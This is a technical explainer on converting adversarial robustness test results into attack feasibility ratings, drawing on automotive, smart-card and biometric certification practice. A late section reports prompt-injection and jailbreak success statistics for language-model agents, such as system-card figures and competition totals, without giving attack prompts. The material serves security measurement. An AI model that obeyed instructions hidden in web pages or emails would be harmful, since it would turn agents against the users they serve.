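# Converting adversarial robustness test results into attack feasibility ratings

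## What a robustness test reports and what a feasibility rating asks

Adversarial robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model's outputs hold up when testers attack it under controlled conditions. Attack feasibility rating is part of security risk assessment. An analyst considers one way of attacking a product and assigns it an ordinal level (very low, low, medium or high) for how easily someone could carry it out. Both apply when a manufacturer builds a model into a product that somebody might want to attack, such as a car's camera system that reads road signs. Testers report the share of attacks that succeeded, the size of the change they allowed to the input, and the number of tries the attack took. The analyst needs a level because the manufacturer decides what to do about the risk based on that level and the severity of the possible harm.

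An attack feasibility rating cannot be calculated directly from robustness test results. Testers and risk analysts hold different things fixed, and readers need the definitions used by both to see where this causes problems.

### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, but gives it a different label after an attacker adds a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282, uses a narrower definition. The change has to be small compared with a typical or expected input, and the resulting behaviour has to be both significantly different and unwanted. A large sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign is an adversarial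 example under the broad definition but arguably not under the narrow one, because the change is not small.

What attackers can do depends on what they can see. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attack methods against 16 image classifiers, all but two of them hardened in some way, and sorted the attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, that is, how the model's error changes with each pixel. If the model has a defence, this attacker knows the defence too. Black-box attackers do without the internals, and they come in several kinds:

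- A transfer-based attacker has the training data but no information about the target model, trains a substitute on that data, attacks the substitute, and hopes that the result also fools the target.
- A score-based attacker submits inputs to the target and reads back the probabilities it outputs.
- A decision-based attacker submits inputs and reads back only the final label.

Score-based and decision-based attackers also work under a cap on the number of submissions.

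Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose beforehand, such as a speed limit of 120 for a sign that reads 50. The difference matters for risk analysis because the harm often comes from one specific misreading.

### Four figures in a test report

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, y for the correct label, and A(x) for the changed input that the attack produces. For an untargeted attack, Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the model got right to begin with:

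attack success rate = (inputs with C(x) = y and C(A(x)) ≠ y) ÷ (inputs with C(x) = y)

The companion figure, robust accuracy, runs over the whole test set:

robust accuracy = (inputs with C(A(x)) = y) ÷ (all inputs)

In a hypothetical test, a model reads 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack then makes it misread 450 of those 900 and corrects none of the other 100. The success rate is 450/900, or 50%, and the robust accuracy is 450/1,000, or 45%. The two don't add up to 100% because their denominators differ. The formula is different again for targeted attacks, where Dong and colleagues divide by all inputs, including those the model already misread. Anyone who finds "50% success" in a test report therefore has to check the denominator before interpreting the figure.

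The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the tester allows the attack:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x′ is the changed input, and p specifies the norm used to measure the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance over all pixels. Two of the classifiers in the benchmark were trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Some attacks search within a fixed budget. Others look for the smallest change that works, and the tester counts the attack as a failure if that change exceeds ε.

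The query count is the number of times an attack submits an input to the target model and reads its output. It applies to score-based and decision-based attacks. A purely white-box attack runs on the attacker's own copy of the model, and testers usually report the number of iterations instead.

No attack produces the last of the figures, the certified radius. It comes from a mathematical proof about one input x, and it is a number R such that

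C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ R

If an attack succeeds with a change of size d and a certificate covers radius R, the smallest change that alters the label is larger than R and no larger than d. The gap between R and d can be wide. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within R, so a misclassified input can also be certified.

A single accuracy figure from one test configuration is a poor summary of robustness. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack could reverse when they changed the perturbation budget or the number of iterations. They therefore plotted accuracy against perturbation budget and against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries. In their example, two defences both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations of an attack and the other after 100. A table of final accuracies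 would not show this difference.

### From threat scenario to rating

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, treats risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact. Its procedure for determining risk is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) goes through the steps using a car's brakes as the example.

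The analyst starts with an asset and the property that needs protection, here the integrity of the messages that control the brakes. Losing that property leads to a damage scenario in which the car brakes fully without cause at high speed and another vehicle hits it. The threat scenario is the cause, in this case someone sending forged messages to the brake controller. The analyst rates the impact of the damage from negligible to severe, then works out the attack paths, which are the sequences of steps an attacker could take to bring about the threat scenario. Each path gets its own feasibility rating. Feasibility and impact together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. For a sign-reading camera, the threat scenario might be that the car acts on a false speed limit, and one attack path uses an adversarial example.

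Feasibility ratings fall as the effort an attack path requires rises, from high for little effort to very low for very high effort. In the standard's example risk matrix, which Breier and Hou (2026) use in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a path with severe impact has a risk value of 2 if its feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. In their experience, many organisations act on risks with a value of 3 or more, so the feasibility rating alone can determine whether they act.

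A threat scenario often has several paths. The standard's example rule is to give the scenario the rating of its most feasible path:

rating of the scenario = maximum of the ratings of its paths

Suppose an attacker can make a car misread a speed limit either by computing a subtle pattern and applying it to the sign, or by taping a printed sign with a different number over the real one. Under this rule, the scenario keeps the rating of the taped-on sign attack however well the model resists the pattern.

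Breier and Hou define one attack path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and demands no more of the attacker on any factor. While the dominating path exists, the dominated path cannot raise the risk. In their example, an attacker could recover a cryptographic key by measuring a chip's power consumption, but an open debug port in the same unit exposes the same key. The port has to be closed first. Power measurement may then be the easiest path left, and only in that case does resistance to it affect the rating. The same order of work makes sense for a classifier, where an expensive robustness evaluation of one path can wait if an attacker can do the same damage with a roll of tape.

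### The attack-potential table

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but its Annex G gives three examples. One uses only the attack vector, and another uses the exploitability metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Both rate the feasibility of every attack path that needs physical access as very low, regardless of the implementation, so test results cannot affect the rating of such a path.

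The remaining approach scores attack potential, the effort that an attack needs. More points mean lower feasibility. The idea comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation method that laboratories use when they certify the security of IT products, and it has five factors. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness as well as developing and applying the attack. Specialist expertise is the attacker's skill and experience, and knowledge of the item is the information about the target that the attacker must have. Window of opportunity stands for the conditions of access: what kind, and for how long. Equipment is the tools. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values:

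| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
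| Equipment | standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The analyst adds the five values and reads off the rating:

| Sum | Attack feasibility rating |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | high |
| 14 to 19 | medium |
| 20 to 24 | low |
| 25 and above | very low |

An attack that needs an expert (6 points) and up to six months (17 points), with the other three factors at zero, totals 23 points and is rated low. If the same expert can finish within a month, elapsed time contributes only 4 points, the total falls to 10, and the rating is high. This one-step change in elapsed time raises the rating by two levels because the scale assigns 13 more points to six months than to one.

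Breier and Hou found an even larger difference when they changed the attacker but kept the target and its defences the same. They scored an attack that disturbs a vehicle computer with an electromagnetic pulse while the computer checks its own software. For the first attacker, who had unlimited access to a unit and had to work out the method, the sum was 27, which gives a very low feasibility rating. For a later attacker with the same access and a published procedure, the sum was 11, which gives a high rating. Security certification scores working out an attack and carrying it out separately, as identification and exploitation.

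These values are examples, and other tables exist. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that EVITA, an earlier automotive security project, gives 10 points for up to six months, while Annex G gives 17. The expert with six months therefore scores 16 on EVITA's scale, a "moderate" attack potential, compared with 23 under Annex G. A rating is nearly useless for comparison unless it names its table. The parent method has also been revised. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026) is its fourth edition, dated May 2026, and anyone who takes points directly from it should check them against the 2021 values in Annex G.

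The approach has critics in the industry. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who report that its results are inconsistent and often do not match reality, and who single out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand in very different ways. Better test data will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the factor means.

### Fixed attacker, fixed target

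A robustness tester first sets what the attacker knows, how large a change the attacker may make and how many queries are available, then measures how often the model fails under those conditions. An analyst rating feasibility instead starts from an attack that eventually succeeds against a given target, and estimates the time, skill, information, access and equipment needed to carry it out.

None of the five factors is a success rate. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 90% of test images at ε = 8/255. An attacker who already has the model's parameters and can set pixel values directly will then mostly succeed on images like those in the test. The factors score things that the 90% doesn't measure: how long it would take to get the parameters, whether anyone can change individual pixels in the camera feed of someone else's car, and whether a graduate student could carry out the attack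 with public software or it would take a team.

The conditions of the test can matter more for the rating than its result. If the manufacturer keeps the parameters strictly confidential and an attacker cannot obtain them another way, a white-box attack scores 11 points for knowledge, whereas a decision-based attack on a car that the attacker owns may score none. But an analyst can easily assign those 11 points too early. Breier and Hou would rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from a unit bought on the parts market. They also note that physical side channels, such as power consumption, can expose the parameters of machine-learning models.

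A test also usually covers only one step of the attack path. To fool a sign reader, an attacker must obtain or imitate the model, compute a pattern, print it, mount it on the right sign, and wait for a car to pass at a useful distance and angle. A test on digital images covers only computing the pattern. When several steps must all succeed, EVITA gives the combination the rating of the least feasible step. A result showing that the pattern is easy to compute therefore does not make the whole path easy, but a result showing that it is hard limits the feasibility of the whole path, unless the attacker has another way to do that step.

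An analyst can narrow the gap between test results and feasibility ratings by choosing a success rate that would satisfy an attacker and using the robustness curves to find how many queries it takes, rather than finding the success rate for a fixed number of queries. This gives a measure of effort, which is what the rating requires, but it is still in queries, while the rating factor is measured in days.

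Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, met the same difficulty when measuring risk. Their risk measurement framework for machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles has indicators for the extent of the damage and for the effort an attacker needs. They concluded that no single value can represent the effort and that the analyst has to interpret four values individually. A feasibility rating is a single value, so a person has to combine those four values, and the measurements do not determine how.

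The tests are still needed because the time and equipment an attack takes depend on the implementation, and an architecture diagram doesn't show them. Breier and Hou conclude that, for hardware, a very low feasibility rating is a claim of strong resistance whether or not anyone has checked it, and they don't credit resistance without evidence. Their argument largely applies to classifiers too. In their field, the repeatability of an injected fault and the number of measurements a side-channel attack needs both affect the rating through elapsed time. The natural counterparts for a classifier are success rates and query counts, and the table below extends the analogy to the other test outputs.

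| Item in the test report | Factor it could inform | What the analyst still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Elapsed time, through the expected number of attempts; window of opportunity, if attempts are scarce | How many tries the attacker gets, and what a failed try costs |
| Perturbation budget | Equipment and window of opportunity, through what it takes to apply the change | Whether anyone can produce a change of that size and kind outside a computer |
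| Query count | Elapsed time and window of opportunity | Time per query, and any limit on access to the model |
| Certified radius | None directly; it rules out attacks whose changes stay within the radius | Whether real attacks stay within that norm and that distance |
| Attacker knowledge (white-box or black-box) | Knowledge of the item | How an attacker could come by the information |

Attacker knowledge is a condition of the test, not an output, but it is often the easiest entry to place. Specialist expertise has no row because none of the four outputs measures the attackers' skill. An analyst can check whether the attack runs from public software or took its designers months of new work, but this does not affect the success rate.

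### Whether a standard supplies the conversion

An official table for converting test results into feasibility levels would spare analysts much of this reasoning, but as of October 2026 it is unclear whether one exists. The slides, catalogue entries and contents lists that publishers and drafters have released for three candidate documents show no sign of such a table, though an annex could still contain one.

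The newest is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, published in October 2026. ISO describes it as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating security threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle. It explains how attackers can exploit vulnerabilities, what the consequences can be and which measures help. ISO does not present it as a rating scale, though it could contain one.

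ISO/SAE PAS 8475 is closer to the rating, since it builds on ISO/SAE 21434. It develops assurance levels, which scale how rigorously a manufacturer carries out its security engineering, and adds targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack path should have once the security controls are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, presents the target as a way for customer and supplier to agree on the strength of a control. He expected it to appear in an informative annex, and GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) also lists it as informative. A target level does not by itself determine which test result would show that the supplier has reached it.

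Publication of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026) has been delayed. Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026, but the German standards body DIN lists it as a draft with an edition date of July 2026, and Breier and Hou, writing in October, describe it as under publication.

The European draft, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), deals most directly with testing. It is meant to support the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The contents list has clauses on adversarial testing, the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, but no heading mentions a feasibility scale.

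The European draft from CEN/CENELEC also defines cybersecurity risk for AI systems by the magnitude of a loss and the probability of the incident, whereas the automotive standard, ISO/SAE 21434, combines impact with feasibility. A carmaker that tested a model under the draft and rated it under ISO/SAE 21434 would have to work out on its own how acceptance criteria translate into attacker effort.

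The question is also open for ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles, and for the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks. An analyst would need to read all five in full before relying on an official conversion or claiming that there is none.

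## How security certification turns test results into levels

Two related fields, smart cards and biometrics, have turned attack test results into levels for years. Smart-card laboratories attack a chip and add up the effort required. Their method and the automotive attack-potential table both descend from ISO/IEC 18045. Biometric laboratories present fakes to fingerprint and face recognition systems and count how often the systems accept them. Biometric testing is closer to adversarial robustness testing in what it attacks, because a face or fingerprint recogniser is itself a learned classifier.

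### Scoring an attack on a smart card

The chip in a bank card or passport holds secrets such as cryptographic keys, and an attacker can buy or steal one and work on it in private. Manufacturers submit these chips for certification under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international framework for evaluating IT security. In the European scheme, laboratories score their attacks with *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. GlobalPlatform (2026) says its attack experts use the same method. The points below come from the February 2025 text of version 2, but for scoring real products, the applicable text is the final version 2 of 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's catalogue page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024).

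The laboratory carries out real attacks. Testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, and evaluators rarely finish every attack they start. They estimate how much effort the easiest working attack would take someone outside the laboratory, which can be more or less than their own effort. They may extrapolate from partial results if they have measurements that show how the attack scales, but not from intuition or a lucky success.

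The general Common Criteria method gives an attack a single score, while the smart-card method gives it two, one for identification and one for exploitation. Identification covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product. This produces a script, a step-by-step description that somebody else could follow. Exploitation covers the effort of a second attacker who uses the script to repeat the attack on another unit. According to the guidance, the scores are separate because people who rely on certificates need to know how much effort an attack will take once a script is on the internet.

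| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under 1 hour: 0/0; under 1 day: 1/3; under 1 week: 2/4; under 1 month: 3/6; over 1 month: 5/8; over 4 months: 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman: 0/0; proficient: 2/2; expert: 5/4; multiple experts: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0/0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement): 2/2; sensitive (open to particular teams): 4/3; critical (strict need-to-know): 6/5; critical+ (known to a few individuals): 9/not practical |
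| Access to the product | under 10 units: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | none: 0/0; standard: 1/2; specialised: 3/4; bespoke: 5/6; multiple bespoke: 7/8 |
| Open samples | public or not required: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 (identification only) |

The evaluator adds both columns. A total of 0 to 15 earns no rating. Above that, the chip resists attackers with Basic potential (16 to 20), Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) or High (31 or more). A factor rated "not practical" gives a High rating regardless of the sum.

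Some of the definitions would also matter for machine learning. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its parameters, but implementing a newly published attack from a paper takes an expert. The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price, with standard equipment costing up to €10,000 and bespoke equipment over €200,000. A high-end graphics card, the usual tool for computing adversarial examples, counts as standard.

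Whether an attack is "not practical" depends on how people use the product. If the issuer deactivates a lost card's keys within days, an attack that needs a week to extract them is useless. An attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system.

The rating table has no row for success rate, but success rate still affects the score. ENISA counts the units an attacker uses up, partly because some attacks work on a given chip only with a certain probability. Suppose an attack works on one chip in 20 and ruins the chip whenever it fails. The attacker needs about 20 chips on average, which adds 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation. A 5% success rate thus raises the total by only 3 points compared with an attack that always works. If a failed attempt uses up only time, the retries count toward elapsed time instead.

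The number of measurements an attack needs enters the score the same way. An older presentation on the Common Criteria portal includes a rating for an attack that recovers a key from a chip's power consumption and needs at least 100,000 recordings. For the time spent collecting and analyzing those recordings, the evaluators assigned 3 points for identification and 4 for exploitation. The whole attack scored 17 + 10 = 27 points on the scale used at the time.

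### One laser attack, three packages

One example in the guidance is a laser attack. The attacker opens the chip's package to expose the silicon, then fires a laser at it while the chip is running to cause an error at a useful moment, such as during a password check. In this example, the chip is vulnerable and its package is easy to dissolve.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
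| Elapsed time | under 1 month: 3 | under 1 week: 4 |
| Expertise | proficient: 2 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Access to the product | under 10 units: 0 | under 10 units: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | not required: 0 | not applicable |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |

The total of 18 means the chip resists attackers with Basic potential. Exploitation scores higher than identification here, even though it takes less time, because the scale gives more points for the same time and equipment during exploitation.

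ENISA then rates the same vulnerable chip in two other packages. In the first, another package sits on top and resin fills the gaps, so the attacker has to cut an opening without damaging the chip. That adds 1 point to identification and 2 to exploitation, for a total of 21. In the second, the manufacturer has glued two chips together, and the attacker must separate them and rewire the connections. That adds 2 points to identification and 4 to exploitation, for a total of 24. Both totals fall in the Enhanced-Basic band.

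The extra points all go under the access factor. They already cover the additional time, skill and tools, so the evaluator must not count those again under the other factors. An analyst who credits a defence for a classifier can double-count in the same way, by adding points for both expertise and time when both reflect the same obstacle.

### Testers with better access than the attacker

Evaluators often work with open samples, on which they can run any test software or switch off protections. For example, they can scan the chip for weak spots without triggering a protection that would disable it. They can also get samples with known secrets, on which they choose the key themselves and can quickly check whether an attack has found it. Both kinds of sample make the evaluation much faster.

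Real attackers usually don't have open samples, so the evaluator must first describe how someone could attack the ordinary product and then calculate two totals. The first is based on estimates of every factor for an attacker without open samples. The second is based on the effort of the attack as the evaluator performed it, plus points for how hard the samples are to get. The attack's score is the lower total. For example, if an attack totaled 30 points without open samples and 27 with closely controlled ones (22 for effort plus 5 for getting the samples), it would score 27.

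As an exception, the evaluator discards the second calculation and rates the attack as not practical if the attack is not practical without open samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally declares that users in the field cannot reach the function the samples provide.

ENISA also covers attackers who find a substitute for the open sample, called a "sibling product". This is a product on sale that shares relevant features with the one under test but has fewer protections or more functions. If anyone can buy the sibling but its use as a substitute isn't publicly known, obtaining it scores 2 points.

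### Grading spoofs by effort

Phone makers and banks need to know whether a face or fingerprint recogniser will accept a fake, which its ordinary error rates don't measure. The false accept rate measures how often the system accepts a random wrong person who makes no effort to deceive it. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that such rates are of little use for judging resilience because they leave out an active attacker, so the Android team added a rate for spoofs. Android's strongest class allows at most one false acceptance in 50,000 but up to 7 accepted spoofs in every 100, a rate 3,500 times as high.

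Showing a fake to the sensor is called a presentation attack. Fakes made by the same method, such as printed photographs or gelatin fingers, form a species, and testers measure the share of accepted fakes separately for each species. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, takes these terms from ISO/IEC 30107-3.

The species are graded by the time, skill and equipment needed to make them. Level A fakes need the least, and Level B fakes need more. An appendix to the preceding edition, FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), calls these attack potential levels, the same idea of effort that smart-card evaluators use. A list of terms on the Czech site nlfnorm.cz, apparently from ISO/IEC 30107-3, also includes an acceptance rate "at the given attack potential". The ISO/IEC 19989 series, *Information security — Criteria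 and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, also links the two practices by applying the Common Criteria to biometric products.

### Pass marks and sample sizes

The FIDO Alliance and Android set the numbers that decide whether a product passes. A FIDO laboratory tests six Level A and eight Level B species on 15 people. Components that unlock a device may accept at most 15% of fakes at the two lower certification levels and 7% at the two higher ones. For remote identity checks, where a person's selfie must match an identity document, the limits are 7% for any one species and 4% for all species combined.

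Android sorts recognisers into three classes. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives these limits for the share of accepted spoofs:

| | Class 3 (strongest) | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species together | 0–7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Level A | at most 7% | at most 20% | at most 30% |
| Level B | at most 20% | at most 30% | at most 40% |
| Any single species | at most 40% | at most 40% | at most 40% |

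A recogniser that accepts 15% of Level A and 25% of Level B fakes misses Class 3 but may still reach Class 2. Besides limiting spoof rates, both classes require that a compromised operating system cannot read or inject biometric data. A Class 3 phone can go 72 hours before requiring the PIN or password, while phones in the lower classes require it after 24 hours at most, and also after four idle hours or three failed attempts.

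For each face species, Android testers enrol at least 10 people and make at least 10 attempts on each, so the minimum is 100 attempts, although the project recommends enough of them for a margin of error of five percentage points. The rate is

spoof acceptance rate = (successful unlocks over all enrolled people) ÷ (enrolled people × attempts per person)

The testers first look for the presentation that works best. They move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees, change the lighting, bend a paper photograph at the cheeks and smudge the lens. They then count attempts only at the most successful position, because the rate should describe the system's weakest point. They must also show that the fake would fool the recogniser with spoof detection switched off. Otherwise, poor fakes could lower the rate and make the product look more secure than it is.

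The limits are policy choices, and they have changed. An early FIDO draft from 2018 required rates below 20% for most species and below 50% for every one. The alliance lowered the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% limit for a lower level a year later. Its laboratories also went from 25 test subjects to 15, and from six Level B species to eight. The final draft of ISO/IEC 30107-4, the international profile for mobile devices, also raised the recommended minimum from three species to six. Critics have called Android's 7% limit lenient, and Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported the view that strong protection should mean an error rate closer to 1%.

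### Two uses for a success rate

Smart-card evaluators convert a low success rate into effort, which gives them a single number. Biometric testers first fix the effort by choosing the species of fake and its grade, then use the success rate to decide whether the product passes. FIDO applies the same success-rate limit to both grades, so the grades determine which fakes the laboratory must try. Android allows more successes for Level B, accepting that a more determined attacker will get through more often.

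Only the smart-card total translates readily into a feasibility rating, because it measures the effort behind a successful attack. A biometric pass means that most of the tested attacks failed. If a phone accepts 5% of Level A fakes, an attacker with those means fails 19 times out of 20, even in the best position the laboratory found. An analyst can't tell from this result how much effort the attacker would need to succeed in most attempts, or whether the attacker can keep trying.

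An analyst can combine the two designs by deciding what success rate the attack path needs, finding the lowest-effort grade of attack that reaches it, and scoring the effort of that grade. Suppose a classifier fails against 4% of low-effort attacks, 30% of medium-effort attacks and 85% of high-effort attacks. A path that needs to work half the time requires the high-effort attack. If one success in four is enough, the medium-effort attack will do, and the path becomes more feasible although the test results are the same.

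### What carries over to adversarial examples

This scheme needs agreed grades of attack, and there appears to be no agreed catalogue of them for adversarial examples. The biometric catalogues don't provide one, even though their targets are learned classifiers. Android's procedure for faces mainly covers copies of the user's face. It leaves out patterns that fool the recogniser without resembling the user, which are the closest biometric equivalent to adversarial examples. The Android Open Source Project notes that researchers hadn't shown such patterns to work against depth-based face recognition, but it thinks they could plausibly succeed in future and intends to revise the procedure if they do.

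Several rules would transfer well. White-box testing of a classifier resembles work on an open sample, because the tester has access that most attackers lack. An analyst could then apply the two-calculation rule to the result, scoring the white-box attack plus the effort of obtaining the model, then scoring an attack without the model, and using the lower total. A public model that the manufacturer used as a starting point would be a sibling product, and an attacker could develop the attack on it. The check for valid fakes also has a counterpart, because an adversarial example that doesn't fool an undefended model provides no evidence about the defence.

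The split between identification and exploitation fits adversarial examples particularly well, because one person can spend months computing a pattern and then publish a file that anyone can print. If an attacker extracts a secret that all units share, such as a master key, during identification, smart-card evaluators generally give no points for exploitation. When every car in a fleet runs the same model, its parameters are a similar secret, although a second attacker still has to place the pattern where a camera will see it.

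The smart-card points transfer badly to adversarial attacks. Suppose an expert buys a face-recognition lock, works on it for two months with an ordinary graphics card, and finds a printed pattern that opens every lock of that model. Identification scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. A layman can then print the pattern within an hour, which adds 2 points for standard equipment. The total of 13 is too low for any rating, and an attack that a less skilled person could assemble in a few days from public code would also get no rating. Under the automotive example values, the expert's two months of work score 23 points, which means low feasibility. The smart-card experts set their points for attacks on chips, where even a simple laser attack needs specialised equipment, so the scale can't distinguish between software attacks like these.

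The grades would also be harder to define. Making a gelatin finger takes roughly the same effort for any phone, so a laboratory can grade the species once and measure the success rate afterwards. With an adversarial example, the attacker can often raise the success rate by using more iterations, more queries or a larger change to the input. A grade would have to cap all three, and the result would depend on the caps. Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when the ranking of two defences reversed as the perturbation budget or the number of iterations changed.

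Any catalogue would need regular updates, because an attack takes less skill once somebody publishes working code for it. For a new type of smart-card attack, the certification body sets a date after which the work of first developing the attack no longer earns points. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to both of its levels in 2023. Whoever maintained grades for adversarial examples would similarly have to move attacks to lower grades over time, and each rating would need to include its date and the name of the table used.

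The pass marks can't be applied to other systems without reassessing the harm. A 7% limit is tolerable on a phone partly because the phone soon requires a PIN instead. An altered road sign has no such lockout. If 1,000 cars pass it and each has a 7% chance of misreading it, about 70 will act on a misreading.

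## Attack success rates

A 5% attack success rate can mean that every attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of working, or that the attack always works on one target in twenty and never on the rest. In the first case, an attacker with a day to spend can repeat the attack until it works. In the second, repeating it on a resistant target is pointless, and the attacker has to find a vulnerable one. These cases deserve different feasibility ratings, but the percentage alone doesn't show which one applies.

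### What testers count

Testers of image classifiers usually calculate success rates per input, including or excluding inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) ran untargeted and targeted attacks on the same hardened classifier. The median change they needed, in the ℓ2 norm, was 0.72 to produce any wrong label and 1.16 to produce a label chosen in advance. When the size of the change is capped, an untargeted success rate therefore tends to overstate the chances of an attacker who needs a specific wrong label.

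Testers of language models more often count attempts or goals. Much of the recent data comes from jailbreaks, which get a model to give an answer it would normally refuse to give, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as a web page or an email. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading for jailbreaks, because the usual figure is the share of goals that attackers met, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal often counts as met if any one of many attempts succeeds.

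Anthropic gives both counts in its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts in each test scenario. These are the results with the model's extended thinking on and no additional safeguards:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% of 8,000 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Computer use | 0.54% of 2,800 | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

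The two tests have nearly identical attempt rates, but their successes are distributed differently. In the computer-use test, about 15 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, which had a success rate of 7.5%. The rate in the other 13 scenarios was zero. In the coding test, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios.

The share of attackers who succeed at least once is yet another figure. Gray Swan, an AI security company, describes a prompt injection competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so attacks succeeded against every model. Because successes averaged nearly 19 per participant, the share of participants who succeeded at least once could be far above 3%, but these totals don't show whether a few participants found most of the attacks.

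Some testers also leave out attacks that never reach the model. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic calculated the success rate over only the attacks that each model encountered. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. An analyst who uses such a rate still has to multiply it by the chance that the model encounters the attack. If the agent opens the poisoned page on only one visit in ten, 8% becomes 0.8% per visit.

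An attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, to the language model Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak, and counted the requests that produced at least one successful answer. The share was 100% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% when another language model also graded how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

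Errors by an automatic judge accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of harmless answers, about 63% of requests will show at least one false success after 100 such answers. Checking is easier for image classifiers, since a program only has to compare two labels. But the tester still has to decide whether a misreading in one video frame counts as a success, or whether the car must also act on it.

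### Two readings of 5%

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and about 95% after 59. At ten minutes each, 59 attempts take just under ten hours. The example table in ISO/SAE 21434 gives zero points for an elapsed time of up to a day, so this attack gets the same elapsed-time score as one that always works.

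Suppose instead that the attack always works on 5% of inputs and never on the rest. An attacker who has to use one particular road sign then has a 5% chance of success, however many attempts they make. If the attacker can choose between signs, the same formula applies, with the number of signs in place of the number of attempts. If weak signs (those on which the attack works) occur independently, a district with 59 signs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. An attacker with a copy of the model can find it offline, without any failed attempts on the road.

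Many image classifiers always give the same label to the same digital image, so repeating an attack on them helps only if something changes between attempts, such as the starting point of the attack's search, or the light and viewing angle outdoors. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so repeating an identical request can produce a different answer.

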